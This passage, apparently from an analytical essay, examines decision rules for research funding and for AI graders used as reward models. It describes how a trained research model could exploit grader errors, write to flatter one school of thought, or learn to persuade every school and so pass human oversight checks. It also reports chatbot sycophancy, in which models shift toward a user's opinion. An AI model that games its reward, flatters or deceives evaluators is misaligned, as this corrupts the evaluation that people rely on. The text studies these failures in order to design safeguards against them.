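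The number of recommenders did not set the weights either. The Freedom and Fairness tracks had three each, but the Freedom track's recommendations totaled $14 million and the Fairness track's totaled $1.8 million. Tallinn's choice of whom to defer to presumably explains much of this gap.

The process has two weaknesses. A project can get money from one enthusiast even if most of the other recommenders think it harmful. Recommenders can also withhold support from a good application because they expect someone else to fund it, which leaves more of their own share for other favourites. Oliver Habryka, who built the S-Process, discusses this problem with Chen in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. He answers that the funder decides last and can check whether anyone is gaming the system.

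The fund expected to distribute another $20 million to $40 million through its 2026 rounds, so the method is workable. Its announcements don't compare the grants' later results with what an average would have funded, so they give no evidence that the method picks better research.

### What a research model would learn from each rule

A funder applies a decision rule to proposals that already exist. If a developer uses the grader as a reward model, the rule also shapes what the research model writes.

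| Reward | What the model learns to do | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Make whichever change adds most to the total | Drift towards the school with the most weight or the widest range of scores |
| Lowest verdict | Remove whatever the harshest school dislikes | Bland work that offends no school |
| Highest verdict | Raise one school's score as far as possible | Work written to please that school |

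Suppose one revision of a draft would gain 2 points from School 1 and another would gain 2.5 points from School 2. With weights of 60% and 40%, the first adds 1.2 to the weighted average and the second adds 1.0, so training favours the first. After thousands of such choices, the model could be writing almost entirely for School 1, although School 2 has 40% of the weight.

Rewarding the lowest verdict could teach the model to repeat a safe result, add caveats and leave out every claim that a school might reject. Proposal Y's scores of 6 and 5 don't show whether it is this kind of work or a good experiment on when evidence from current models stops carrying over, which both schools would like to see. A developer could ask raters from each school how much they would learn from the work, and reward a draft only if at least one school expects to learn a lot. A low quantile helped reward models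 reject harmful answers, but that result is no guide to grading research, because a paper can avoid objections by saying nothing useful.

If only the highest verdict counts, the model has no reason to answer a school's critics. It may learn to repeat the school's favourite arguments in its vocabulary. The blind test can't catch this, because members would recognise the reasoning as theirs. A better check is to have members of the other school look for factual errors and faulty steps.

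### How training exploits the grader's errors

Any of these rewards will also teach the model to exploit mistakes in the predictions. Suppose the real quality of a model's drafts and the grader's error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one point. If the developer keeps the best-scoring of 100 drafts, that draft will score about 3.5 points above average, and half of that will be error. Training selects for high scores much more strongly than choosing among 100 drafts does.

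Verdicts from several schools offer some protection if their errors are independent. In the same example, averaging two such verdicts would raise the real gain from 1.8 points to 2.0 if both schools valued the same quality. But one grader produces both verdicts, so it will often make the same mistake in both. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the real gain stays at about 1.8. Similarly, training chatbots against several reward models at once reduced exploitation in experiments but did not eliminate it, because the models had errors in common.

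A grader that swaps the two schools' verdicts can still match the overall spread, as the error per rater showed earlier. If the schools were weighted 60 and 40, training on the grader's weighted average would favour the wrong school. The grader therefore has to pass its tests for each school separately before anyone trains on its grades.

The most direct safeguard is to have human raters from every school score a sample of the research model's new work throughout training, and to stop training when their scores no longer rise with the grader's. Ye and Benton's experiment supports this, since their stand-in expert's falling scores revealed the problem. But a model that had learned to persuade every school would pass this check.

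It seems wiser not to train on the contested part of the verdict. A developer could reward only what experts of all schools can check, such as whether the calculations are right and whether an objection succeeds. Each school's verdicts would then be used only to decide which finished work people should read. Training would reward the model less for flattering a school, but it would not teach the model to choose important questions.

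### Raters who exaggerate

Once ratings influence funding or training, raters have a reason to misreport them. In the example with three proposals, School 2 honestly gives X a 3, and X wins with an average of 6.0. If School 2 gives X a 1 instead, X's average falls to 5.2 and Y wins with 5.6. School 2 honestly rates Y a 5, so exaggerating gets it a winner it values 2 points more than X.

Economists use "regret" to mean the most that someone could gain by misreporting. An and Du describe how developers train auction programs to keep regret low by searching for profitable lies and penalising the program for each one. They warn that a weak search misses some lies, so a rule may look safe in training and fail later without anyone noticing. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if three or more outcomes are possible, every voting rule that doesn't rely on chance or let a single voter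 decide will sometimes reward a dishonest vote.

Some rules make exaggeration harder, however. One school's raters gave the deception paper 8, 7 and 8. If the rater who gave a 7 reports a 9, the school's mean rises from 7.7 to 8.3, but its median stays at 8. Using the median doesn't prevent a whole school from exaggerating together, and raters can still push down a rival under a Borda count. If each school chooses its own proposals, School 2 can get Z by honestly naming it, but schools are then tempted to leave shared favourites for other schools to choose.

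A builder can also separate the two uses of a rating by training the grader on raters' scores for a fixed set of older papers, when no grant depends on those papers. Raters would still know that their scores influence later verdicts, but any one exaggeration would have a small effect and be hard to direct at a particular verdict. Fleisig and colleagues also mention control items, which are so clear that no reasonable rater could disagree about them. These items reveal careless or extreme raters, such as a sceptic who gives a 0 to an experiment that other sceptics consider flawless, but not raters who exaggerate only on contested papers.

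### Users who pick the school they like

If a grader lets users choose the weights, some will put all the weight on the school they already agree with and present its verdict as the grader's. A laboratory that wants to release a model could report only the verdict of the school that rates its safety tests highest, and an author could do the same with a paper.

The grader may also lean towards the user without being asked. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a chatbot can represent many views across all its users and still repeat each user's own view back to them. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both models shifted towards the user's opinion on contested questions, and when they changed position, it was seldom for good reasons. Both models are now old, and neither was trained as a grader. But Vishwarupe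 and colleagues also cite a mathematical result that reward models trained on ratings biased towards agreement strengthen this tendency, which could affect a grader whose builder lets users rate its verdicts.

A builder can reduce the risk by keeping the user's opinions out of the prompt, and can measure it by having the grader assess the same paper for a supposed sceptic and a supposed enthusiast. Each school's verdict should be the same for both users. The output should also show every school's verdict by default, with the user's weighting alongside. An organisation that uses the grader for grants or releases could publish its weights and decision rule before it sees any verdicts, so that it can't adjust them to get the answer it wants.

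These measures take little effort, but the search described earlier found no published grader on which anyone could have tested them. A user can still ignore an unwelcome verdict, though the measures make it easier for others to notice.
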